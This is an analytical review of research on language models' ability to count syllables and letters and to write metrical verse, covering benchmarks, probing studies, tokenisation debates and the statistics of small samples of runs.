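Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 3 per cent of correct lines. A haiku passes only if all three lines pass, so a model that wrote only correct haiku would pass about 91 per cent of the time (0.97³). If the verifier wrongly rejected 10 per cent of correct lines, the same model would pass about 73 per cent of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are random, but they tend to recur on the same words. Matthews and Hamilton found that GPT-OSS 20B used the word "quiet" in 66 per cent of its poems. Because the three vowels in "quiet" are adjacent, the rule described above would count one syllable instead of two. A verifier that relied on this rule alone would miscount a line in most of this model's poems and unfairly favour a model that used "silent" instead.

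A verifier may also pass bad poems. If a share *s* of a model's haiku are correct, and the verifier passes a share *a* of the correct ones and *b* of the incorrect ones, the reported score will be

score = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

If *a* is 91 per cent and *b* is 5 per cent, a reported score of 75 per cent means that about 81 per cent of the haiku are correct. To find *a* and *b*, testers have to mark a sample by hand and compare the results with the verifier's. They should do this before publishing a score, since even a few hundred poems would reveal a habitual error like the one with "quiet".

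False passes matter more when a system keeps generating poems until one passes the verifier. In Sharma and colleagues' system, a small language model, Phi-3 mini, writes haiku until the verifier counts 5-7-5, so every haiku that gets through is correct by the verifier's count. But suppose the model writes a correct haiku one time in five, and the verifier has the error rates just given. Out of 1,000 attempts, the verifier would pass 182 of the 200 correct poems and 40 of the 800 incorrect ones, so 18 per cent of the haiku that listeners heard would be wrong.

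Even so, this kind of loop can help a great deal. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026), models writing Greek rhymes on their own produced valid poems in 0 to 4 per cent of attempts. With an outside program checking the rhymes, the best of them, Claude 3.7, reached 73.1 per cent. Some categories contained only two test cases, but the overall difference is far too large to be due to chance. The higher figure measures the model and the program together, so it should not be quoted as the model's own ability.

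### Counting in a given text: PhonologyBench

For the syllable test in PhonologyBench, Suvarna and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from romance books and Reddit short stories and used pronunciation software to produce the answer key. Each model received a sentence and a definition of a syllable, and its answer was correct only if the total matched the key exactly. The models are from 2023 and early 2024, so the scores are out of date.

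| Who or what counted | Sentences with the right total |
|---|---|
| One human annotator | 90.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 55.3% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6% |
| A rule that counts the letters a, e, i, o and u | 12.1% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 6.9% |

Marking whole sentences gives lower scores than marking single words would. In an eleven-word sentence like the one about the cabin, a model that counted each word correctly 95 per cent of the time would get the total right only 57 per cent of the time, assuming its errors never cancelled out. Claude 3 Sonnet may therefore have counted the syllables of most words correctly. On the same assumption, GPT-4's score would correspond to counting about 88 per cent of words correctly.

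Errors do cancel out in practice, as in the cabin sentence. The vowel-letter rule counts one syllable too many in each of "meets" and "woods", but it ignores the letter y and so counts one too few in each of "randomly" and "family's". Its total, 16, is therefore correct. LLaMA-2 also made four mistakes, two in each direction, and the numbers it wrote beside the words add up to 16. But it gave its total as 11, which is the number of words. In another printed example, it listed the nine words of a ten-syllable sentence and answered nine. The model apparently counted words instead of syllables, which a reader could not tell from the totals alone.

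The human score of 90.0 per cent deserves more caution than it usually gets. It comes from one annotator, an engineering graduate with a working knowledge of English, who scored 93.3 per cent on sentences with one clause and 86.7 per cent on longer ones. These figures match 28 and 26 correct answers out of 30. The overall score is their unweighted average, although nearly three-quarters of the benchmark's sentences have one clause, so the annotator probably marked a small sample with equal numbers of each type, perhaps 60 sentences in all. If so, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 80 to 95 per cent.

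It is also unclear whether the annotator or the key was wrong when they disagreed. PhonologyBench separately tested the same pronunciation software on single words, where it exactly matched the reference pronunciation for 62.4 per cent of common words and 52.8 per cent of rare ones. A wrong vowel or consonant usually leaves the number of syllables unchanged, so the syllable key must be much more accurate than this. But PhonologyBench reports no check of the key by hand, and some of the annotator's "errors" may be the software's.

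A few disputed pronunciations can't raise GPT-4's score from 23 per cent to 90. They would matter much more for a model that scored 88 per cent, because it would be hard to tell whether the model counted worse than a person or just pronounced "family" differently.

### The same test with a different prompt

*P-CoT* (Jang, Ahn and Shin, 2025) tested 12 newer models on almost the same set of sentences, 993 in all. It compared PhonologyBench's plain request with two kinds of longer prompt. One added three or five examples. The other presented one, three or five of the same examples as a conversation in which a teacher defines a syllable and has a student find the vowel sounds in each word before adding them up.

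| Model | Plain request | Best result with examples | Best result with teacher and student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 19.1% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.1% | 26.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.6% | 13.5% | 41.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2% | 32.9% | 32.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13.6% | 23.5% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o | 20.8% | 20.9% | 22.2% |

GPT-3.5-turbo's syllable-counting score tripled when only the prompt changed. Under the plain request, it scored lower than GPT-4o, a much stronger model, but with a better prompt its score was more than twice GPT-4o's highest. The low scores under the plain request were therefore poor evidence of what some of these models could do.

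For syllables, Jang and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim that their method consistently improved performance in all the models. GPT-4o's gain is small enough to be chance, and two of the three versions slightly lowered its score. Ministral 8B fell from 15.6 to 10.8 per cent with one example but rose to 26.5 with three. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 27B, the ordinary examples worked at least as well as the classroom. The last two columns of the table above also slightly overstate the results, because they show the best of several attempts.

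It isn't clear which part of the prompt helped. Asking for the vowel sounds in each word makes a model write out its working. This, rather than the use of a teacher and a student, may explain most of the improvement. A comparison with PhonologyBench weakly supports this. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 55.3 per cent on that benchmark, while the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 20.2 per cent on Jang and colleagues' version of the plain request. In the answers that Suvarna and colleagues print, Claude 3 Sonnet works through the sentence word by word. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly replied with just a number, that could explain its lower score, but Jang and colleagues don't discuss it.

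### The newest counting scores

The most recent published syllable scores come from Calegario and Valença, who ran their tests between December 2025 and February 2026, so the scores cover models from the generation of Claude Opus 4.6, not the leading models of late 2026. Their task was also harder than giving a total, because a model had to divide a line of Portuguese verse into poetic syllables and mark the stressed ones in a special notation.

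Of the models that had no extra training for the task, Claude Opus 4.6 did best. With its reasoning mode off and three examples in the prompt, it got 25.8 per cent of 500 verses exactly right. GPT-4.1 got 9.2 per cent. A model could fail a verse for one misplaced stress mark, so Calegario and Valença also calculated an F1 score for the division into syllables alone. This score combines the share of the model's syllables that are correct with the share of the correct syllables that it found. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.8 per cent on this measure and GPT-4.1 scored 76.5 per cent.

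F1 and exact matching can give very different scores for the same verse. The answer key divides "Verdade, que entre vós se há confundido" into 11 poetic syllables, with "se há" as one of them. Claude Opus 4.6 split "se há" in two but got the other ten right. Ten of its 12 syllables match ten of the 11 in the key, so it scores 87 per cent on F1 but zero under exact matching.

Nine reasoning models did even worse, and none of them reproduced any of ten verses exactly. This is weak evidence that reasoning models can't count syllables. Ten verses is a very small sample, and a model with Claude Opus 4.6's success rate would have a 5 per cent chance of getting all ten wrong. Chance is unlikely to explain nine such scores, though, and Calegario and Valença found a better explanation in the outputs. One model used up its token allowance on reasoning and broke off partway through its answers. GPT-5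 Nano returned nothing for 80 per cent of the verses, and other models put the stress marks in the wrong place. DeepSeek-R1, which mostly followed the format, scored 77.5 per cent for dividing verses into syllables, about the same as GPT-4.1. Calegario and Valença present these results as preliminary, and expect that a larger token allowance and a better prompt would recover many exact matches.

Training on the task helped far more than examples did. After training on 7,040 verses, GPT-4.1-mini matched the answer key exactly on 81.8 per cent of the test verses, compared with 3.6 per cent before. The key for both the training and test verses came from Aoidos, a program that applies rules of Portuguese pronunciation. Calegario and Valença point out that some verses have more than one legitimate reading. A model trained on Aoidos's choices will learn to prefer them, so part of the improvement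 may be closer agreement with Aoidos on these verses.

### Writing to a set count

The 2023 study of controlled generation found that models were poor at writing to a set length, which is very easy for people. Giving the models examples made their results worse.

More recent models seem to write 5-7-5 haiku in English quite reliably, but the evidence is thin. In a study of speech, Sharma and colleagues had Gemini write 500 haiku for their test recordings and later removed two for breaking the pattern. If the rest were correct, Gemini got 99.6 per cent right. But they don't say which version of Gemini they used or how they checked the poems. If they only noticed the two while reading the poems aloud, they may have missed others. They didn't intend the figure as a measure of Gemini's ability.

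The Japanese study by Oddi and colleagues is more careful about form. They asked six models for haiku with 5-7-5 morae and a suitable season word, and kept asking until each model had produced at least three acceptable poems for every season. A candidate that broke either rule was out. The acceptance rates are an odd mixture:

| Model | Candidates that met both rules |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 100% |
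| LLM-JP (1.8 billion parameters) | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% |
| Gemma-2B | 83.3% |
| LLaMA-2 (Japanese version) | 78.6% |
| StableLM-7B (Japanese version) | 62.5% |

LLM-JP, the smallest of the six models, beats GPT-5, which should make readers wary of treating the table as a ranking.

Oddi and colleagues don't report how many candidates each model produced. They mention 24 target haiku in their settings, which would fit GPT-5's 91.7 per cent (22 out of 24) and StableLM-7B's 62.5 per cent (15 out of 24). But no whole number out of 24 gives LLaMA-2's 78.6 per cent, so the totals probably differed. If GPT-5 did get 22 out of 24, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 98 per cent. For a model with 24 out of 24, it runs from about 86 to 100 per cent. These scores therefore can't establish that Gemini 2.5 or LLM-JP is more reliable than GPT-5, although StableLM-7B does look worse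 than the leaders.

The other reason is that the models didn't write whole poems in one go. The software generated each haiku line by line, with the earlier lines as context. Oddi and colleagues chose this method because it let them enforce the mora count strictly, though it sometimes made the lines fit together less well. Someone who simply asks a chatbot for a haiku doesn't get this help and may see a lower success rate. A missing season word was also enough for rejection, so the table doesn't show how many of the failures were counting errors.

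The model with the higher acceptance rate wrote haiku that were easier to tell from human ones. In a survey, 144 students at Japanese universities guessed whether haiku came from a person or a model. They were right 59 per cent of the time in the questionnaires with poems by LLM-JP, which never missed the form, but only 52 per cent of the time, close to chance, in those with poems by StableLM-7B, which often did. The students saw only poems that had met both rules, so they couldn't identify StableLM-7B by its failures.

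A poem's form may also require more than the right number of syllables. *Chandomitra* (2025) tested models on a Sanskrit metre that requires 32 syllables in a fixed pattern of light and heavy ones. In one result, 21.6 per cent of the outputs had 32 syllables but consistently broke the pattern, so a verifier that only counted syllables would have passed them.

### Checking a finished poem

There is less evidence about how well models check a poem's form. *Neo-Classic* (2026) tests whether models can judge the form of classical Chinese poems, which have strict rules for rhyme and for parallel couplets, pairs of lines that match in structure. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model tested, scored 59 per cent on rhyme and 55 per cent on parallel couplets, while human experts scored 86 and 80 per cent. When the models got the form right, they were better than the experts at putting lines in a sensible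 order. The models were not judging poems they had just written, so the scores are little evidence of whether a model would notice its own mistakes.

Testing whether a model can check its own haiku is difficult, because it can score well by always approving them. Suppose a model writes correct haiku 92 per cent of the time, and a tester asks after each one whether it is 5-7-5. If the model always answered yes without counting, it would be right 92 per cent of the time, and this score would rise as its haiku improved. The tester would need to collect enough of the model's faulty haiku, mix them with correct ones, and report separately how often the model accepts each kind.

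## Why models get letters and syllables wrong

When a model miscounts the letters in a word, its defenders usually blame the tokeniser. The model never received the letters, they argue, so the mistake comes from how text reaches the model and is no evidence about how it reasons. The argument has three premises:

1. The tokens that a model receives contain no letters or sounds.
2. The model therefore lacks the information about letters and sounds that the task requires.
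3. If it had that information, it would count correctly.

Tokens certainly leave out spelling and pronunciation, but whether this explains the errors can be tested. If it does, a search of a model's internal vectors should find little information about spelling or sound. Errors should also depend on how the tokeniser splits a word, and models should have little trouble with similar tasks where the tokens contain all the necessary information.

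### Searching for sounds inside a model

Liao and Shi looked for information about pronunciation in models' hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes on to the next. Their main tool was the linear probe, a simple formula fitted to those vectors. To predict how many syllables a word has, the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted syllables = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

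The *h* values are the numbers in the hidden state at the last token. The researchers fitted the weights *w* and the constant *b* on 80 per cent of a list of 2,000 common English words and tested the probe on the rest, without changing the language model. If the probe does well on the test words, the hidden states must contain something related to the number of syllables. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one might learn to work out pronunciations itself, and we could then conclude little about the model from its success.

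The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. The best layer scored 0.71 in Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, and 0.63 in GPT-2. When Liao and Shi replaced the hidden states with random numbers, the score was about zero or below.

Another probe classified pairs of words as rhyming or not. Liao and Shi left out rhyming pairs with the same last three letters, so the probe could not simply match endings and had to handle pairs like "night" and "kite". In the three largest models, the probe scored about 80 per cent at the best layer, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

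Although these models learned only from text, they have incomplete information about sound, which is enough to refute the claim that a model cannot know how many syllables a line contains. The signal was usually stronger in the early and middle layers than at the output, so tests that ask for a count, as PhonologyBench does, may underestimate what a model has learned.

### Slashes and syllable boundaries

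The tokeniser may still make this information harder to learn. Liao and Shi tested this by putting slashes between the letters, so that the model received "boy" as b, /, o, /, y, and then refitting the rhyme probe. They also tested ByT5, a family of models that reads single bytes, usually single letters in English text.

| Model | Parameters | Rhyme probe, ordinary text | Rhyme probe, with slashes |
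|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 66.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-neo | 2.7 billion | 72.4% | 83.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 80.8% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 79.8% | 85.1% |
| ByT5-small | 300 million | 80.1% | not tested |

At each model's best layer, GPT-2 with slashes did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B without them, although Llama has about 65 times as many parameters. ByT5-small's best layer also matched Llama's. This is good evidence that coarse tokens obscure rhymes.

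However, when Liao and Shi asked models directly whether two words rhymed, adding slashes did not reliably improve the answers, so a probe can find information that the model does not use.

For syllables, Liao and Shi measured how far a word's token boundaries are from its syllable boundaries. Their measure, the syllabification–tokenization alignment distance (STAD), looks at every gap between two letters and records a 1 if there is a boundary and a 0 if there isn't. "Musical" has six gaps. Its syllables are mu-si-cal, but Llama 3's tokeniser splits it into mus and ical:

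| | m–u | u–s | s–i | i–c | c–a | a–l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllables | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows differ at three of the six gaps, so the distance is 3/6, or 0.5. The measure is rather crude. If the syllables are straw-ber-ry, "strawberry" scores 2/9 both as a single token and when split into str, aw and berry, although a model might find one much easier than the other.

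Liao and Shi compared 1,000 words they call aligned, which have a distance of zero, with 1,000 misaligned words, which have a distance above 0.25. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the syllable probe scored 0.94 on the aligned words and 0.79 on the misaligned ones. Most of the other models showed a similar gap.

Token counting could explain the gap. An aligned word has exactly as many tokens as syllables, so a probe can get it right without any information about sound. The results for BERT, an older model that attaches a position to every token, suggest that this happens. On aligned words, the probe scored 0.999 at BERT's input layer, before the model had processed the word, almost certainly by reading the position of the last token.

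A probe that predicts a word's individual sounds benefits less from this shortcut, and its gap between aligned and misaligned words was much smaller. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best scores were 0.39 for aligned words and 0.35 for misaligned ones. This gap is a fairer estimate of how much misalignment affects the model's information about pronunciation.

Models also gave considerably better answers about the syllables in aligned words. They may have used the same shortcut, since counting tokens gives the right number of syllables for every aligned word. If so, the tokeniser would still cause the errors on other words, but by supplying a misleading number rather than by hiding the sound. The aligned words may also be easier, since they include every one-syllable word that is a single token. Liao and Shi acknowledge that most of their analysis is correlational.

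They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 4,200 examples, including 1,200 about pronunciation. Each answer in the syllable examples contains the word in the International Phonetic Alphabet, followed by a count of its vowel sounds. Training improved the model's results on words it had not seen, even though its tokeniser had not changed, and lowered its scores on two general benchmarks by only about one percentage point each. Tokens may make syllables hard to learn, but a model can still learn a good deal about them if the training data spells out the sounds.

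### Do the errors follow the tokens?

If tokenization causes miscounting, the way a word splits into tokens should affect how often models miscount. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested this with 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a large text corpus. Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, had to answer with only a number, so they could not write out any working.

Of the four tasks, the models were best at counting a given letter, such as the four s's in "mississippi", with an average of 77.3 per cent correct. They averaged 48.0 per cent at counting the different letters in a word, 43.6 per cent at giving the position of a letter's first occurrence, and 32.4 per cent at giving the position of its last.

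Uzan and Pinter then calculated how strongly success was correlated with various properties of the word. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 would mean that success fell in perfect step as the property increased. These are the averages across the seven models:

| Property | Counting a letter | Finding its first position | Finding its last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the word | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
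| Average letters per token | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Correct answer | −0.31 | −0.31 | +0.07 |
| Length of the token containing the letter | – | −0.23 | −0.15 |

The number of tokens in a word had almost no relation to whether models counted a letter correctly. This is evidence against explanations that depend on how a particular word is split, such as Dataconomy's idea that a model counts the tokens containing an r. Models did worse on longer words and on words in which the letter occurred more often.

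Uzan and Pinter also found negligible overlap between models in the words they got wrong when counting letters. If token boundaries largely decided the errors, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini should often fail on the same words, because they use the same tokeniser.

The result doesn't rule out tokenisation as a cause, though. Every model in CharBench received every word as tokens, and a correlation cannot detect a cause that is present in every case. A model might count badly because tokens lack letters, however many tokens there are. The number of tokens could also have two effects that cancel out. Splitting a word into more tokens makes them shorter, so their letters may be easier to recover, but it also gives the model more pieces to add up.

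Tokens do matter for finding a letter's position. To say that the first e in "cheese" is at position 2 (counting from 0), a model has to know both that a token contains the letter and where in the token it is. For GPT-4o, the best model in the study, the length of that token was the strongest predictor of failure, with correlations of −0.25 for the first position and −0.26 for the last. The correlation was weaker on average across the models.

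None of the averages in the table is large. A correlation of −0.31 accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in whether models were right.

The link with the correct answer may also arise because most letters in a short word appear only once. A model that usually answered "one" would get most questions right and fail whenever the true count was higher. Uzan and Pinter did find that models tended to count too few. Mistral 7B probably did well at counting letters because low guesses are often right, not because it counts well. It beat Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times its size, by almost 10 percentage points at counting a letter, but lost to it on the other three tasks. Its success at counting also had one of the strongest negative correlations with the true count (−0.53).

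### A correct count that never reaches the answer

A model's usual guess matters more when it is no more likely to be correct than the other answers. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, gave models 10,000 unfinished sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most likely next token as the answer. The correct answers were evenly divided among one, two and three, so guessing would score about 33 per cent.

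The models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, had 2 to 9 billion parameters and scored close to chance. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Versions trained to follow instructions mostly alternated between "1" and "2" and scored around 40 per cent.

Datta and colleagues also fitted linear probes to predict the count from the hidden states, and tested them on different words. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time in most layers. They could recover the correct count even when the model went on to give a wrong answer. These models therefore seem to have most of the information they need to answer correctly, and the premise that they lack it looks false, at least in its simple form.

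Some of the information is lost before the model answers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes scored above 90 per cent on single tokens in the early layers, above 80 per cent at the end of the word, and below 80 per cent at the end of the sentence, where the model predicts its answer. Datta and colleagues found no single part of the model that specialises in carrying letter counts between these positions.

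A successful probe shows that the count is easy to recover from the model's hidden state, but not that the model has counted. If the hidden state for "strawberry" contains separate traces of its r's, a probe could learn to add them up even though the model never does. A probe can also benefit from word length, since words with three r's tend to be longer than words with one.

Datta and colleagues go further and claim that the last layers actively suppress the correct answer. Part of their evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, skipping the layers in between. This shows roughly which answer is most probable at that point. They tracked the gap in probability between the model's eventual answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the usual "1" by about 30 percentage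 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, the final layer's effect was about 7 points.

This part of the argument is less convincing than the probes. The sample contained only about 100 cases per model, and the model answered wrongly in all of them. The wrong answer must therefore end up more probable than the correct one, so a gap has to appear at some layer. The gap can also widen because the wrong answer gains probability, even if the correct answer loses none. The same measurements on questions the models got right would help show whether the last layers suppress the correct answer in particular.

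A second experiment avoids this problem. Datta and colleagues ran a sentence for which the model favoured the correct answer, saved the model's internal values, and copied them one part at a time into a run on an altered sentence. Copying a helpful part should restore the correct answer. Copying the values from one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in the late layers of Qwen2.5-3B instead made the result about 10 to 15 per cent worse. This supports the idea of suppression, but the effect is modest and limited to one component of one model.

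Larger models in the same families and instruction-trained versions behaved much the same, so Datta and colleagues call the failure structural. That may be true of models up to 9 billion parameters. But GPT-4o scored 89 per cent at counting a letter in CharBench, which suggests the claim doesn't hold for all models, even if some of its correct answers were to easy questions where the answer was "one".

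### Probable and improbable answers

*Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation, which doesn't depend on tokens, for why a model would answer "one" when its hidden states point to three. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of text from the internet, so they should lean towards probable text even when a task has only one correct answer and its probability is irrelevant.

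They derive this from Bayes' rule. To choose the most probable output for a given input, a model has to maximise

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is how well the input fits a possible answer, and the second is how common that answer is in general. When a task has one correct answer, the first factor should be zero for every other answer, so the second should make no difference. But a model's estimate of the first factor is never perfect. Suppose a model is given a list of 29 words to count, and its estimate favours 29 over 30 by two to one. If "30" is five times as common in text as "29", the product of the two factors favours 30 by five to two, and the model gives the wrong answer.

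McCoy and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on eleven tasks. In one task, the models had to decode sentences written in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Some sentences were natural ("Are they now building a bridge of their own?") and others were improbable strings of words ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the most probable sentences correctly but only 13 per cent of the least probable, although a program that moves the letters back would do equally well on both.

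Some of the mistakes changed a single letter. In one, GPT-4 wrote that people's names "were changed for security reasons" when the correct word was "chanted". It got every other word right, so it could clearly decode rot-13, but here it produced the more likely sentence.

How common a task was also affected accuracy. Rot-12 is no more complicated than rot-13, but people rarely use it. GPT-4 got at least half the messages right with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common online, and fewer than 3 per cent with any other shift. Tokenization can't easily explain this, since every shift turns a sentence into an equally strange jumble of letters. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, so not all models have this weakness.

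GPT-4 also makes errors that tokenization doesn't explain. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was a probable sentence and 53 per cent if it was an improbable one. Hidden letters can't account for this gap, because the task only requires knowing the words and their order, which the tokens provide. When GPT-4 had to swap each "the" or "a" with the word before it, its accuracy ranged from 83 per cent for probable answers to 2 per cent for improbable ones.

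These results undermine the premise that a model would succeed if it had the information, but they don't show that a model can't reverse a list. McCoy and colleagues stress that they are comparing how hard tasks are, not claiming that any are impossible. They used simple prompts without written working, and they expect that adding it would raise the scores considerably. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024.

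McCoy and colleagues also gave the models a spelling test and found that they could reliably spell their tokens. Together with the probe results, this is strong evidence against the idea that models have no access to letters. More plausibly, the tokeniser makes their information about letters less certain. When a model is unsure of a word's letters, it is more likely to give a common answer.

On this view, letter counts should usually be too low, because one and two are much more common answers than three or four. Uzan and Pinter's models tended to undercount, and Datta and colleagues' Qwen and Gemma models defaulted to "1". The view also fits the bug report in which GPT-4o rejected its own correct count for "strawberry". The model had already spelled the word out by then, so the tokeniser is unlikely to have caused the error in the last step.

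Nobody has tested the combined explanation directly. One test would be to train two models on the same text, one with ordinary tokens and one with single letters, and compare how strongly each is biased towards common answers. If the single-letter model still undercounted, tokenization would matter less than most people assume.

### The dispute over H-Test

Lee and Lim (2024) make a stronger version of the tokenization argument in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*. They argue that models trained on text cannot learn what language looks or sounds like, however large they become. They compare such a model with Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has learned every fact about colour vision in a black-and-white room, but she seems to learn something new when she first sees red.

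The H-Test benchmark consists of ten tasks that people find easy at a glance. A model is given 50 short texts labelled A or B and has to label a new one without being given the rule. In one task, the A texts contain the same word twice in a row ("Book wall fast fast jumps"). In others, they rhyme, end with a punctuation mark, or have a stray capital letter. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and five of the six models in the main comparison scored between 44.8 and 52.3 per cent.

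The sixth model, Claude 2, scored 60.4 per cent across ten tasks of 200 items each, which is too far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing to be luck. On rhymes it scored 77.5 per cent. Given these results, the paper's title was already slightly too strong.

Lee and Lim found that using a larger model from the same family or providing more examples often did not improve scores. Training GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples of each task made no significant difference, and asking models to write out their reasoning generally lowered scores. In one case, a model asked to label "Kangaroo in the park Umbrella." wrote about nature, tranquillity and the weather, although the correct label depended only on the full stop.

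That answer also points to a problem with the test, since the model may have registered the full stop without guessing that the rule was about punctuation. Lee and Lim hid the rule because a model asked whether "elephant" starts with a vowel could work out the answer from memorised facts. As a result, H-Test measures the ability to discover an unstated rule as well as to detect letters and sounds. One critic found that the token vectors of Mistral 7B clearly distinguish capitalised words from others, so a model of this kind contains at least some of the relevant information.

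Other critics blamed the low scores on tokenisation and, with some evidence, expected larger models to overcome it. *The “spelling miracle”* quotes a Google team that found in 2022 that models can learn to spell almost perfectly at sufficient scale, even though they never see individual characters. One critic added that the spelling accuracy of Google's PaLM rose from 32 per cent in its smallest version to 89 per cent in its largest, with the same tokeniser.

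Lee replied that tokenization could not account for all ten tasks. A repeated word is easy to detect from tokens, because the same token normally appears twice, yet most models still failed. He also argued that if scale were the solution, some of the 15 models tested should have shown gradual improvement. The critics answered that abilities often appear suddenly once a model is large enough, so a lack of improvement among smaller models proves little. They were right, but this also makes their prediction hard to refute until a larger model is available.

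GPT-4 had already scored over 80 per cent on H-Test. Its accuracy on repeated words was 98 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent for GPT-3.5. Lee accepted that a model that reads tokens must therefore be able to solve the tasks, and admitted that he did not understand how. When he and Lim used GPT-4 again a few weeks later, they could not reproduce the result. GPT-4o then achieved a similar score, and its score replaced GPT-4's in the paper.

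So the critics' forecast held up, but their explanation is harder to confirm. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Lee and Lim also narrowed their claim to models trained only on language, so it doesn't cover these two, which can process images. Yet learning to process images doesn't seem to be enough on its own. Lee and Lim compared an open 34-billion-parameter model with a version that had also learned to process images, and the second still scored about 50 per cent.

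## Repeated runs and several constraints at once

Lee and Lim's unrepeatable GPT-4 score illustrates that a success rate holds only under stated conditions, including the model version, prompt, temperature, reasoning mode and any tools. Changing one of them can invalidate an old figure. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered a short question correctly in 100 of 100 runs. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt from a working product, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs with one version of that prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

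### What a few runs can show

Even under fixed conditions, a handful of runs gives only a rough idea of the success rate. If a model's true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* runs is

P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a model succeeds in 7 of 10 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 35 to 93 per cent, which covers both a model that usually fails and one that hardly ever does. A model with a true rate of 35 per cent would succeed 7 or more times in only about 2.5 per cent of such sets of 10 runs, and one with a true rate of 93 per cent would succeed 7 or fewer times about as rarely.

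When every run succeeds, the formula simplifies to *p*ⁿ. A model that fails 26 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of ten successes in a row (0.74¹⁰), so ten out of ten rules out only failure rates above about 26 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The table gives this limit for other numbers of runs.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
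| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A tester needs 299 runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model is at least 99 per cent reliable. If one run fails, the total rises to 473. A single correct answer, which is all most screenshots contain, rules out only success rates below 5 per cent.

These figures assume that the model samples its answers. Under greedy decoding, ten runs are no more informative than one.

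### The car wash test

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four told him to walk, which would leave the car at home. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the question to this post and counts 943 comments in the discussion that followed on Hacker News, a forum for programmers.

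Within days, Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, had put the question to 53 models once each, and 11 chose to drive. He then ran every model ten more times:

| Correct out of 10 | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GLM-5, GPT-5 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 1 or 2 | 7 | DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-OSS 120B |
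| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The share of correct answers barely changed on repetition. The scores add up to 106 correct answers in 530 runs (20 per cent), compared with 11 in 53 (21 per cent) in the first round. Wunderlich writes that the results got worse, but the number of passing models fell from 11 to 5 because a pass now required ten correct answers instead of one.

Ten runs per model are enough to distinguish Claude Opus 4.6 from GPT-5.2, but not to rank the models near the top. Grok-4 was right in all ten runs and GLM-5 in eight. If two equally reliable models failed twice in 20 runs between them, both failures would come from the same model 47 per cent of the time. A model with a true success rate of 90 per cent would have about a one-in-three chance of getting all ten right.

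A model that fails ten times in a row may still be able to answer correctly, because ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 per cent. Wunderlich says that the correct answer isn't accessible to the 33 models that never gave it in ten runs, but one of them, Perplexity's Sonar, had answered correctly in the first round. Another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also failed all 20 of Jo's runs with the bare question, but was right in 17 of 20 when Jo told it to play an expert and set out the situation, task, action and result in order.

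A jump from 0 to 17 is clearly not luck. Jo also credits details about the user with another 10 percentage points and retrieved background information with 5, because the score rose to 19 and then 20. Twenty runs per prompt are too few to support such small differences. If two prompts were equally good and produced three failures in 40 runs, all three would fall on the same prompt 23 per cent of the time. Jo acknowledges that the confidence intervals are wide.

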